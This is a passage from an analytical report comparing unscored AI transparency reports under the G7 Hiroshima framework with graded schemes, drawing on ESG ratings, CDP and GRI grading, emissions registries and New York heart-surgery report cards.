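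To hold companies accountable for false reports, Ema and colleagues called for a prohibition on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under their proposal, government AI safety institutes and international bodies would help companies write accurate reports, regulators and courts would act against deception, and journalists, academics and campaigners would look for false claims. Outsiders would struggle to find false claims without access to a company's records, and the working paper suggests leaving audits to schemes outside the Hiroshima framework.

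The researchers are sympathetic to the framework. Ema's laboratory led work on a handbook that helps companies write their reports, and Ema invited at least one company to take part. These ties do not discredit the interviews. However, the researchers interviewed only organisations that had already chosen to report, so they did not hear from any company that stayed away because it feared scores or saw no benefit in a scheme without them.

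### What the first reports contained

The OECD's summary of the first 20 reports was positive, and its press release began by saying that leading AI developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure" (OECD (2025)). But the OECD had not verified the companies' answers, so the summary was evidence only of what the companies said about their systems. Even without giving grades, an organisation can make companies look good by presenting their claims as findings.

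Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed campaigners, staff at AI companies and some of the framework's designers. The survey drew 110 responses, mostly through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group, so it is a poor guide to opinion in the field as a whole. The findings about the reports, however, come from reading them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one member of the team has since joined Amazon Web Services.

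The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and half had 17 pages or fewer, according to the list in Bogen and colleagues' appendix. Length is a poor measure of substance. For example, TELUS Digital's report was the second longest, at 43 pages, despite all the sections that did not apply to it.

Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one focused on models. About a third of the reports linked extensively to other documents. A reader comparing how two companies test their models might therefore have to match a general policy with an account of one product, or follow links to pages that the companies have since changed.

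Bogen and colleagues found that most answers, even the relatively detailed ones, were high-level and hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly distinguish what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. They described red teaming and safety tests but rarely gave error rates or test scores to show how well these worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but drew out little about how. On privacy, for example, companies tended to write that they had policies and practices but gave little detail about them.

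The framework's supporters may have made it harder to tell companies' plans from their current practice. At an event in November 2025, Ema encouraged companies to report even if their systems were incomplete and to describe future plans where they had not yet acted. This is sensible advice for a company that might otherwise stay silent, and a company that clearly labels a plan admits that something is missing. But readers may assume that a company has already carried out any plans it doesn't label.

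Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail than others, even though they have the staff to give more. Some developers of large models sent long reports that relied on their own published policies but were vague about how these worked in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers with links. Smaller organisations more often answered the questions directly.

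Fear of criticism could explain this, but so could convenience. A large company has already published hundreds of pages about its models and may see no reason to repeat them, whereas a small one has little to link to. The study does not quantify how much detail each group provided. Microsoft also wrote the longest report, even though it is well known.

### How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered

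Three of the framework's questions invite a company to admit limits or reveal something specific. The table shows how the companies handled them in April 2025.

| Question | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it use metrics to evaluate risk, and with what caveats? | Some risks are hard to quantify, and scores may need rechecking as systems change | Describes its tests and research but gives no caveats | Refers to its website |
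| When does it test in secure environments, if at all? | Particularly for unreleased models, sensitive data and some red teaming | Tests in "appropriately secured environments" | Refers to its website |
| Does it have a programme to detect threats from its own staff? | Yes, with a dedicated team | Mentions a dedicated team in comments on another part of the form | Refers to its website |

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is the most forthcoming of the three. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that it describes its training data only "at a high level", partly to protect trade secrets. It also distinguishes a plan from current practice by saying that it is still considering whether to follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. These are real limits, but neither is a failure. When asked about incidents, OpenAI describes how it logs, investigates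 and sometimes discloses them, but gives no example of one that led it to change its safeguards.

OpenAI chose GPT-4o as an example of its red teaming. It said that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of the model for several months before its release. It did not mention the rushed internal tests of the same model that the *Washington Post* had reported. Both accounts could be true because they concern different tests, but a reader who relied on OpenAI's answer would learn only about the more impressive ones.

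In one answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Google says that external groups designed their own tests for Gemini 1.5, with some working full-time and others one or two days a week. Google does not say in that answer what the testers found. In its answers on identifying risks, it describes frameworks, testing teams and industry partnerships, but acknowledges no test that went badly and no safeguard that fell short.

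Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains little information of its own. In 32 of the 39 answers, Anthropic only directed readers to other pages, mostly on its Transparency Hub, a website that describes its safety practices. Those pages may be detailed and frank, but Anthropic can edit them, so a reader who follows a reference later may not find what Anthropic was reporting in April 2025.

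The form asks which kinds of information a company publishes, from a list that includes the results of safety tests, effects on human rights and significant limits on a model's performance. In one of the few direct answers, Anthropic replied that its public documents included all of them. To check this, a reader would have to find each item and decide how much detail was enough.

KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, has been unusually open about how it wrote its 17-page report. At the November 2025 event, KDDI's Koichi Takagi said the company had replaced "your organization" in each question with its own name and used tools such as ChatGPT to draft the answers. According to the University of Tokyo's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026), Takagi said this worked well because the framework asks companies to reorganise information they have already published.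 Colleagues then reviewed and adjusted the drafts. This was efficient but unlikely to reveal a weakness that KDDI had not already disclosed.

Many of the specific facts in OpenAI's report also come with links to earlier publications. The answers about threats from staff may be new information. Wang and colleagues had found a programme to address such threats only at Anthropic, but a few months after their cut-off date both OpenAI and Google told the OECD that they had a dedicated team. The companies may have published this in the meantime, or the researchers may have missed it. If it was new, the companies disclosed it in response to a direct question, without being graded. But the information reflected well on both companies, so it does not show that they would have admitted to having no such team.

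### What companies say they gained

Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed valued preparing a report at least partly for its effect inside the company. Staff from different departments had to agree on terms, decide who was responsible for what and collect policies that nobody had put together before. Bogen and colleagues also describe the process as a useful way for organisations to clarify responsibilities and identify gaps.

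At the November 2025 event, Rakuten, an online retailer, said it had found that it could adapt many of its existing IT controls to AI. Fujitsu said it had brought together its research, ethics, quality and security departments and its overseas offices. Naohiro Furukawa had been solely responsible for AI governance at ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, since 2020. He said that answering difficult questions had revealed aspects of the work that he had overlooked.

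Furukawa's account is the clearest evidence that the framework can help a company find its own weaknesses. But a company can learn something important from the questionnaire without telling the public, and the University of Tokyo's report of the event does not say what Furukawa had overlooked or whether ABEJA fixed it.

The evidence for these gains is otherwise weak. The companies had all chosen to report, and their representatives were giving one-minute talks at an event promoting the framework. The organisers had asked three of them to talk about its benefits. Bogen and colleagues asked organisations in their survey whether completing the report had encouraged them to change internal policies, but do not say how many answered yes. Records of company policies before and after reporting would be better evidence.

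Even if the gains are real, they do not depend on the absence of scores. Companies would also have to coordinate their departments to answer a graded survey, and a confidential questionnaire could help them find gaps even if nothing were published. Companies might answer a graded survey more carefully, or they might spend the extra effort on presentation.

### Why removing the scores was not enough

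Companies still have something to lose by admitting a weakness, because the OECD publishes their answers under their names, where regulators, customers and competitors can read them. NTT, another Japanese telecommunications company, said at the November 2025 event that it had received more enquiries from institutional investors since publicising its work on AI governance. Such attention gives companies a reason to file a report and to make it flattering. The Future of Life Institute's index also gives credit for filing a report.

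The framework does little to reward frankness. OpenAI's caveats and Anthropic's references to its website both count as answers, and a company that admitted to skipping a test would appear on the same list as one that said its testing was rigorous. The rules may even favour vagueness, because the OECD can remove a company for an inaccurate report, and a general statement is much harder to disprove than a precise one. A company's lawyers might well prefer "appropriately secured environments" to a description of which tests take place where.

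These incentives match the prediction that ungraded public reports would describe many policies and disclose few failures. The three American reports fit that prediction well, but they do not prove that incentives were the cause. The questionnaire had no question about failures, and some companies may have thought they were irrelevant.

The Future of Life Institute's survey does not settle the question either. In its account of testing, OpenAI's 2025 Hiroshima report has no admission comparable to the one the company made to the Institute in 2026 about early internal use. OpenAI may have been franker with the Institute because it expected a grade, but the difference could also come from the questions. The Institute asked specifically about internal use and outside testing, while the Hiroshima questionnaire covered model testing in general. The answers also concerned different models and came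 more than a year apart.

Nobody has given a graded version of the Hiroshima questionnaire to similar companies, so the effect of leaving out the scores is unknown. Graded companies might give more precise answers to earn points, as they did for Stanford's index, or they might refuse to take part, as the Tokyo interviews suggest. There is also no confidential version for comparison, so it is unclear how much the companies are holding back because their answers are public.

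Version 2.0 makes it possible to test whether more specific questions lead organisations to acknowledge more gaps. Sixteen organisations reported in both 2025 and 2026, and the OECD scored neither set of reports. If these organisations acknowledged more gaps in 2026, the new wording would be one likely reason, although new laws and changes in their own practices could also have contributed. Researchers would need to compare the answers topic by topic and count an empty box as an admission only where the form leaves no other way to answer.

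## Environmental and social reporting, with and without ratings

Outsiders can seldom compare a company's Hiroshima report with what the company did. Researchers have had more success checking what companies report about pollution, because American power companies and factories must file records of the fuel they burn and the toxic chemicals they release. These records are an imperfect check because companies compile them themselves, but the law gives companies much less choice about what to include.

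### A voluntary registry of emission cuts

In 1995 the US Energy Department set up a registry where organisations could report their greenhouse gas emissions and any cuts they had made. The department did not grade the reports. It kept the rules flexible to encourage as many organisations as possible to take part, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006). A company could report its total emissions, its reductions, or a single project. By the 2004 reporting year, 417 organisations had filed reports.

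Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions that electric utilities reported to a voluntary registry with their actual emissions. Participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose. Emissions fell at the utilities that did not participate.

The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007) describes an earlier version of the study. Kim and Lyon took eight years of registry reports and calculated actual emissions from fuel data that utilities had to give a federal regulator. Of the 550 reports they analysed, 323 (59%) coincided with an increase in emissions. Lyon said the companies were not lying but taking advantage of lax rules. They could report on the whole company or on selected projects, and measure a reduction against any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical figure.

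A hypothetical utility shows how much these choices matter. It emitted 10.0 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1987, 10.6 million in 1990 and 11.2 million this year. It estimates that it would have emitted 11.6 million this year without its efficiency programme. Replacing an old boiler cut emissions at one plant from 0.8 to 0.5 million tonnes.

| What the utility reports | Change in million tonnes |
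|---|---|
| Whole company, compared with 1987 | +1.2 |
| Whole company, compared with 1990 | +0.6 |
| Whole company, compared with its estimate for this year without the programme | −0.4 |
| The boiler alone | −0.3 |

The boiler figure is true, but a reader who sees only that row will think the utility's emissions are falling. The 0.4 million tonnes may be a real saving too, although nobody can observe what the utility would have emitted without its programme.

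Participants' emissions could have risen even if their projects helped, because participants tended to be large utilities facing growing demand, and a utility that sells more electricity usually burns more fuel. Carbon intensity, which adjusts emissions for output, is a fairer test of whether a company became cleaner. Kim and Lyon found that joining the registry had no significant effect on carbon intensity.

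The gap between reported reductions and total emissions also appeared across the industry. NRDC, an environmental campaign group, told the US Senate that a hundred power companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects by 1999, but it estimated that the industry's carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 were 25% above their 1990 level.

In the published study, participants tended to be under strong pressure from regulators, but utilities under more pressure from environmental groups were less likely to take part. The 2007 version had suggested that pressure from these groups encouraged participation. Kim and Lyon interpret the published result as a sign that the groups regarded the programme as greenwash. If so, joining was unlikely to win them over.

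The Energy Department tightened the rules in 2006 so that participants had to report reductions across the whole company. Kim and Lyon thought this would help, but they believed only compulsory reporting to a common standard would solve the problem. The Hiroshima framework has a similar weakness, because a company can choose whether to describe one well-tested model or its practices as a whole.

### What companies did after a bad rating

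A low rating can change a company's conduct as well as its reports. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied several hundred companies whose environmental records an independent agency rated for socially responsible investors. They expected the strongest response from companies with poor ratings, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. The agency expanded its coverage during the study period, so they could observe companies that had not chosen when they were first rated.

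Companies with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none, according to Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015). Some of this might have happened anyway, because a company with an unusually bad record has more room to improve and often drifts back towards the average. The comparison with unrated companies makes these effects less likely to explain the whole difference.

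Ratings may also affect unrated companies. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can ratings have indirect effects?*, found that companies often reduced their emissions when more of their peers were rated. The size of the effect depended on competition, regulation and, for rated companies, whether their own rating was good or bad.

These results are some of the most encouraging for supporters of scorecards because they concern actual pollution rather than companies' descriptions of it. But toxic releases are unusual in that companies must report them publicly by law. To look cleaner in those reports, a company had to release less or illegally file false figures. On most of what ESG raters assess, it is much easier for a company to look better without changing its behavior.

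### Ratings for promises and ratings for results

Most ESG raters give companies credit for policies and targets as well as for results. In *Tilting the wrong firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft (2022) tried to find out which mattered more to the ratings. They divided 169 measures from a commercial database, covering 7,232 companies, into promises and results. For example, they classed safety training for staff as a promise and injury rates as results.

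Bams and van der Kroft then had to combine these measures without deciding whether, say, carbon emissions matter more than wages. They compared each company with every other company in its industry. One company beat another only if it did at least as well on every relevant measure and better on at least one, so a company with lower emissions but more injuries than its rival did not beat it. Each company's score was the number of companies it beat minus the number that beat it, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. They calculated one score for promises and another for results.

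Bams and van der Kroft examined three sets of ratings and found that they rose with companies' promises but were unrelated or negatively related to results. Overall, companies that promised more did not perform better, even 15 years later. The best-rated tenth of companies in each industry had 40% higher emissions than the market benchmark and more than three times as many controversies. Bams and van der Kroft concluded that the ratings were inflated and misled investors.

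Bams and van der Kroft (2026) have since changed their minds about part of this in a new version of the paper, which covers 9,130 companies in 77 countries up to 2022. They still find that ratings rise with promises, which they now call "aspirations". The table shows how many standard deviations a rating changes when a company's score for promises or results rises by one standard deviation.

| Rater | Better promises | Better results |
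|---|---|---|
| MSCI | +0.39 | No clear change |
| FTSE | +0.55 | No clear change |
| S&P | +0.55 | −0.03 |
| Sustainalytics | +0.19 | −0.05 |

These figures come from the simplest comparison, but the pattern holds after adjusting for company size, industry and country. For example, companies with policies and targets for reducing carbon dioxide emissions had ratings 0.15 to 0.76 points higher on a ten-point scale. Actual emissions had a detectable effect only on S&P's ratings, where a company that halved its emissions would gain about 0.015 points.

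In the new version, unlike the earlier one, promises companies made in the most recent four years predict better results. Companies follow through most clearly on green investment and more weakly on cutting their direct carbon emissions. For business ethics, labour practices and privacy, there is little sign that promises lead to improvement. Bams and van der Kroft now describe many highly rated companies as in transition, and argue that investors are helping them change.

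This is a reasonable reading, but four years is a short time, and new laws or cheaper technology could have produced both the promises and the improvements. The measure of promises also includes how much a company reports, so raters may partly be rewarding companies for reporting more. In each version, a company can get a better rating before its results improve, when a rater cannot yet know which promises it will keep. AI graders who give credit for safety frameworks face the same difficulty, as the weakened commitments to pause development show.

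Companies also have a financial reason to make promises. Investors who had signed the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment held more shares in companies that promised more, but did not respond to better results. When these investors owned more of a company in transition, its cost of raising money from shareholders tended to be lower afterwards.

The 2022 version tests whether reporting alone can reduce financing costs. A European Union directive required large companies in Germany and Austria, but not in Switzerland, to report more about their social and environmental performance. Financing costs at the German and Austrian companies fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to those at Swiss companies. Bams and van der Kroft attributed this to inflated ratings, though investors may have valued the extra information itself.

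Direct pressure from investors can have a similar effect. Hastreiter (2024) studied Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that presses large emitters to act on climate change. The study compared how the coalition's target companies and other companies changed over time. The coalition had no effect on companies' climate disclosures or emissions. It led companies to set more ambitious medium- and long-term targets, but not short-term ones, for which managers would soon have to show results. This effect came only from companies that investors may have selected because of what they already knew about them.

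### Higher scores within a month

*ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) tests how companies respond when a rater changes its marking scheme. The rater, Sustainalytics, gave each company a raw score on dozens of criteria, multiplied each score by a weight and added up the results. Raising a criterion's weight therefore gave companies more to gain from improving on it.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia followed monthly scores from August 2009 to September 2019. When Sustainalytics raised a criterion's weight by one percentage point, companies' raw scores on it rose in the same month by about 14% of a typical change. A company can write a policy that quickly, but it can't rebuild a factory. The effect was strongest for criteria on how prepared a company was, many of which concern policies on matters such as money laundering or data privacy.

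Cornaggia and Cornaggia found no sign that the increases in scores predicted fewer harmful incidents over the next year, and scant evidence of any link to toxic chemical releases over two years. If the higher scores had reflected better conduct, at least one of these should have fallen. We would expect these results if scores improve faster than outcomes when graders rely on what companies tell them.

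Companies could influence their scores because Sustainalytics sent them a draft and invited corrections and new information. Stanford's researchers do the same for AI developers. A correction may be honest. Some companies may have had a policy for years and mentioned it only when it began to count toward their scores, which would give the rater better information without any change in the company's conduct.

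Sustainalytics might also have changed how it measured a criterion when it changed the criterion's weight. That would explain why raw scores became more volatile at those times, but not why they tended to rise. The effect was also larger for companies with more ESG-focused investors or more revenue from Europe, where customers have long cared more about corporate responsibility. This suggests that companies were trying to please investors and customers.

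Chatterji and Toffel's results are compatible with these, because how companies respond to a rating depends largely on which indicators the rater chooses. A company with a bad rating for pollution may have to pollute less to improve it, whereas a company that loses marks for lacking a policy only has to write one.

### Why raters disagree

Two raters often reach different conclusions about the same company. The correlation between ESG ratings averages between 0.54 and 0.61, compared with more than 0.9 for credit ratings, according to Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets*. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings moved together perfectly.)

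*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) divides the disagreement among six raters into three parts. The percentages below are as Cornaggia and Cornaggia report them, and the examples are invented.

| Source of disagreement | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | Both raters assess worker safety, but one counts injuries and the other looks for a safety policy |
| Scope | 38% | One rater assesses political lobbying and the other ignores it |
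| Weights | 6% | Both assess emissions in the same way, but one makes them count for more |

Raters who agreed on how much each topic matters would still disagree about most companies. On worker safety, for example, a company might do well with one rater by writing policies and badly with another that looks at its results.

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi found in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022) that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, the opposite of what we would expect if the disagreement came from a lack of information. Disagreement also rose when new laws forced companies to disclose, so the pattern was not just due to unusual companies choosing to be open. Raters disagreed more about results than about policies, and disclosure seemed to widen the disagreement about results more.

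A likely reason is that raters have little to interpret when a company discloses nothing. If it publishes no information about injuries, they may all give it a low score or an industry average. Once it reports four injuries per million hours worked, each rater has to decide what counts as a good figure, which companies to compare it with, and whether to include contractors. A policy is easier to score because it either exists or doesn't. A cautious company may therefore prefer to publish a policy and withhold its injury figures.

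Some disagreement among raters is legitimate. MSCI says its ratings focus on what is financially material, so a company could harm the environment and still get a good rating if the harm posed little risk to its profits. Shared ownership is a less legitimate source of disagreement. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025) found in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* that raters gave higher ratings to companies with which they shared a large shareholder. Some of these companies later performed worse, and raters without that connection did not score them as highly.

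Scope also explains some of the differences between AI scorecards. In December 2025, OpenAI scored below average in Stanford's index of openness but came second in the Future of Life Institute's index of safety practices. A company with mixed results like these can cite the more favorable one.

### How CDP introduced grades

CDP, a nonprofit once called the Carbon Disclosure Project, asks companies how they affect the environment on behalf of investors and large customers. It began with an unscored questionnaire, then added a score for the quality of disclosure in 2009 and a score for performance in 2010, according to *Scoring*, a CDP presentation (Rolfe, 2013). Other CDP pages give slightly different dates.

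Participation was already growing before then. Stanny (2013), in *Voluntary disclosures of emissions by US firms*, found that from 2006 to 2008 more S&P 500 companies answered the questionnaire each year, and more disclosed their emissions and how they calculated them. But many answered without giving any emission figures. Stanny attributes this to companies disclosing as little as they can get away with. The Hiroshima reports show a similar gap between participation and coverage.

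In 2016 CDP combined its two scores into a single letter. *How we score companies is evolving* (CDP, 2016) says that CDP wanted an intuitive measure for companies to track their progress and compare themselves with their peers. A company reaches the D band by disclosing its position, C by showing that it understands its impact, B by managing that impact and A by following best practice. The change made the scores coarser. The GHG Protocol (2016), which sets standards for counting emissions, pointed out that two companies with slightly different scores in 2015 would probably get the same letter in 2016.

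CDP gives a company an F if investors ask it to report and it refuses or sends too little information to assess. CDP stresses that an F is not a judgement on how the company treats the environment. It is more careful here than the researchers who gave AI companies a zero for security because the companies had published nothing about it. But someone who sees only the letters may well assume that a company with an F is worse than one with a D.

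CDP's F penalizes companies for not disclosing, but many are willing to accept it. *'Far Too Many' Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (Portala, 2022) reports that more than 29,500 companies, worth at least $24.5 trillion, received an F in 2022. That is more than the roughly 22,100 businesses that reported through CDP in 2025. The number of Fs also depends on how many companies CDP asks to disclose, so it doesn't measure whether the penalty works. But an F is probably less embarrassing when thousands of other companies have one too.

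The evidence for the effect of direct requests is stronger. Each year CDP organises financial institutions to contact companies that have not reported. In 2025 they approached 1,316 companies that had never done so. CDP (2025) calculates that such requests make companies 2.5 times more likely to disclose. This is CDP's own figure, and it could be inflated if investors chose companies they expected to respond. The finding is consistent with other schemes, such as the election accord, where more companies replied to a senator than to a policy institute.

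Grades have not guaranteed accurate answers. CDP scores companies on how detailed and comprehensive their responses are, using the companies' own data. *TCFD Climate Risk Disclosures*, a study of reports from 2018 to 2020, manually reviewed companies' estimates of how climate change would affect their finances and found the database "strewn with errors". These errors were not necessarily exaggerations, but scorers who missed them could miss exaggerations too. Outside checks may also have become harder, since CDP now requires many outsiders to get a licence before using companies' public answers.

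It is hard to say what effect CDP's letter grades had, because participation grew both before and after CDP introduced them, and investors, customers and governments were asking for more environmental data over the same years. A fair test would compare similar companies that answered the same questions with and without a grade.

### How the Global Reporting Initiative dropped its grades

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which publishes widely used guidelines for sustainability reports, dropped graded levels from its guidelines in May 2013, with the fourth version, G4. Companies that followed earlier versions could declare their report to be at level A, B or C, depending on how many indicators it covered. GRI designed the levels to help companies show how transparent a report was, according to The Accountant.

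According to BSR, a sustainability consultancy and business network, most companies that used the levels thought the system had turned reporting into a box-ticking exercise. BSR says some disclosed indicators that had little to do with their business because each one helped them reach a higher level. The letters were also never meant to rate a report's quality, although a reader could easily take an A that way.

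For example, a software company could reach a higher level by reporting how little waste water it discharged while saying hardly anything about its customers' privacy. G4 was meant to focus reports on the subjects that matter to each company and its stakeholders (IR Impact, *Global Reporting Initiative unveils G4 sustainability guidelines*, 2013). Under G4, a report was either "in accordance" with the guidelines or not, although companies could choose a basic or a comprehensive version. A company missing some required data had to disclose the omission (TriplePundit, 2013). GRI later proposed a single set of nine requirements for every company that reports in accordance with its standards.

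The rule on omissions is particularly relevant to candour. The old levels rewarded companies for adding indicators and let them leave gaps for readers to find, whereas G4 required them to point out the gaps. A company could still give a bland reason for each one, but readers would at least know what was missing.

The levels helped beginners, who could start at C and work their way up. Under G4, a company that began with the comprehensive version had no higher level to aim for. Nobody appears to have measured whether dropping the letters changed how many companies reported or how good their reports were. The effect would be difficult to isolate because GRI changed the content of the guidelines at the same time. The stated reasons for dropping them are still useful evidence, since they came from years of experience with a scheme that gave credit for coverage. Stanford's researchers met a similar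 problem when AI developers earned points for useless disclosures, but they rewrote the indicators and kept the score.

### Scrutiny and selective disclosure

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou measured selective disclosure directly in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), a study of 4,750 companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They compared the share of a company's environmental impacts that it disclosed with the share of its environmental damage that those impacts accounted for. If a company reports eight of its ten kinds of impact, but the missing two cause 90% of the damage, it has disclosed 80% of its impacts and 10% of its damage. The 70-point gap measures how selective it was.

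Companies that did more damage were less selective in what they disclosed, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny. This is encouraging for people who want outsiders to watch AI companies closely, and it fits Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that penalties for half-truths reduce them. But in their model, some companies respond by saying nothing. A company that discloses nothing has no gap, so a small gap is good news only if the company also discloses a lot.

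Some companies play down what they have achieved. Kim and Lyon, in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, call this brownwash, or "undue modesty". A company might do it because some shareholders regard environmental spending as a waste of money. More recently, commentators have called it greenhushing when companies keep quiet about their environmental work to avoid attacks from campaigners who suspect exaggeration or from politicians who oppose ESG.

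The recent evidence that fear is making companies disclose less is weak, and some of it comes from consultancies that sell advice on sustainability. One of them, ERM, found in *Rate the Raters 2025* (2025) that companies now typically engage with far fewer ESG ratings than before, which it interprets as a more selective and strategic approach, not as fear. Companies may also have fewer requests to answer, since ERM reports that Moody's has stopped producing its own ESG scores and CDP has merged three questionnaires into one. A company that ignores a rater may still publish a full report of its own.

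CDP's experience in 2025 does not suggest a general retreat either. Eco-Business' *CDP sees ‘greater than ever’ uptake of disclosures despite ESG backlash* (2025) reports that one of CDP's directors described record interest that year despite the political backlash. CDP benefits from saying so, and the director spoke while companies were still filling in their questionnaires. The number of participants is also a poor measure of greenhushing, because a company can keep reporting to CDP while removing its climate targets from its advertising and annual report. It can also answer fewer questions, as many American companies did when they replied without disclosing their emissions.

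## Heart surgery report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

ESG raters seldom have independent evidence of how a company behaves, but researchers who study heart surgery can count patient deaths. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing heart surgery death rates for named hospitals and surgeons. New York's death rate soon fell sharply, and researchers have argued ever since about how much of the fall came from better care.

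A surgeon can lower a published death rate in three ways.

| Response | What the surgeon does | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | Records patients as sicker than they are | None directly, but the published rates mislead them |
| Avoiding hard cases | Declines to operate on patients who are likely to die | Some may miss an operation that would have helped them |
| Real improvement | Operates better, or works in a better-run hospital | Fewer die |

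Turning away very sick patients may do more harm than exaggerating how ill patients are, but only the exaggeration is dishonest. A surgeon who turns patients away can still report every operation and death accurately.

### How the states calculated the rates

Both states reported on coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery. Both used risk adjustment to avoid penalising surgeons who accepted sicker patients.

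*New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018)* explains the method. Hospitals send the state about 40 facts about each patient's health and background, along with details of the operation and whether the patient survived. Statisticians work out how strongly each risk factor predicts death across the state. They use these weights to estimate each patient's chance of dying, and average the estimates to get an expected death rate for each hospital and surgeon. The published figure is then:

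risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate ÷ expected rate) × statewide rate

The adjustment can reverse the order of two hospitals. In 2015, 3.14% of bypass patients died at Maimonides Medical Center, compared with 2.11% at Buffalo General. But Maimonides had sicker patients, whose expected death rate was 2.28%, compared with 1.25% at Buffalo General. After adjustment, Maimonides had the lower rate, 2.14% compared with 2.62%, although chance could easily explain a gap of that size.

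New York had not planned to name surgeons. The first public figures covered hospitals and appeared in *The New York Times* in December 1990 (Zhang, 2011, *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*). The newspaper *Newsday* then sued for the surgeons' results and published them a year later. Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996), who helped run the programme, recall that the health department resisted the lawsuit because many surgeons did too few operations for their rates to be reliable. Doctors were so angry that the state's advisory committee recommended that hospitals hide surgeons' identities in the data they sent.

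In a 1992 compromise, New York agreed to combine three years of results and name only surgeons who had done at least 200 operations at one hospital in that time. Pennsylvania published results for hospitals and surgeons that November. Its later reports covered surgeons with at least 30 operations and classed their patients' death rates as higher than expected, as expected or lower than expected, according to *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*.

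### How recording more illness improves a death rate

The hospitals being judged also report their patients' risk factors, so they can improve their results on paper. Suppose a surgeon operates on 200 patients and six die. The state's formula gives a patient with chronic lung disease a 6% chance of dying and everyone else a 2% chance, and the statewide death rate is 3%. The hospital might record lung disease in 20 of these patients, or it might record it in 60 of them.

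| | 20 patients recorded with lung disease | 60 patients recorded with lung disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 6 | 6 |
| Observed death rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Expected deaths | (180 × 2%) + (20 × 6%) = 4.8 | (140 × 2%) + (60 × 6%) = 6.4 |
| Expected death rate | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | (3.0 ÷ 2.4) × 3% = 3.75% | (3.0 ÷ 3.2) × 3% = 2.81% |

The surgeon's rating goes from worse than the state average to better than it, although no fewer patients died. Recording lung disease in the 40 extra patients is upcoding if they do not have it.

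Upcoding also hurts honest surgeons. If many hospitals record mild coughs as lung disease, lung disease will look less deadly when the state next calculates its weights. A surgeon who records only genuine cases then gets too little credit for treating them.

Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that recorded illness rose in New York after reporting began. Between 1989 and 1991, the share of bypass patients recorded as having kidney failure rose from 0.4% to 2.8%. Recorded congestive heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%, and recorded chronic lung disease from 6.9% to 17.4%. Patients' health is very unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

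But honest reporting could also explain the increase. Before the state used these records to judge surgeons, a hospital lost nothing by leaving out a patient's lung disease. Once the omission could make a surgeon look worse, hospitals had good reason to record the disease. Fuller records would raise the expected death rate just as upcoding does, but they would make the published results more accurate.

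New York responded to the suspicion of upcoding by checking a sample of the hospitals' submissions against patients' medical records. Chassin and colleagues report that the expected death rate did not change significantly when the state recalculated it from the audited data. If hospitals had been inventing illnesses on a large scale, the audits should have found it.

The audits do not settle the matter, however. After the first audit in 1989, the state did no more until annual audits began in 1992, and much of the increase took place in 1990 and 1991. The 1989 audit also weakens the innocent explanation, because it too found no significant difference between the forms and the medical records. If hospitals were leaving many illnesses off the forms that year, the audit should have found them in the records, unless doctors had not written them down there or the sample was too small. Comparing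 a form with a medical record also cannot show whether a doctor exaggerated the diagnosis in the record itself.

The state still reviews samples of medical records and looks for unusual patterns in the data. According to the New York State Department of Health, hospitals with significant coding problems must correct their data and undergo further monitoring. No AI scorecard involves nearly this much checking.

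Estimates of how much care improved depend heavily on how hospitals recorded illness. New York's risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%, while the unadjusted rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The two differ because patients' expected death rate rose by about a third. If patients really had become that much sicker, 41% is the better estimate of the improvement, but if hospitals were only recording more of the same illnesses, 21% is better. If surgeons had begun to turn away the sickest patients, even 21% is too high.

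### Evidence that surgeons avoided the sickest patients

Risk adjustment should remove the incentive to refuse sick patients, but a surgeon can see differences in risk that the state's data do not include. For example, the form may list diabetes for two patients when one is plainly frailer. Even if the formula is right on average, a surgeon may not want to risk a few unlucky deaths that could ruin their reputation.

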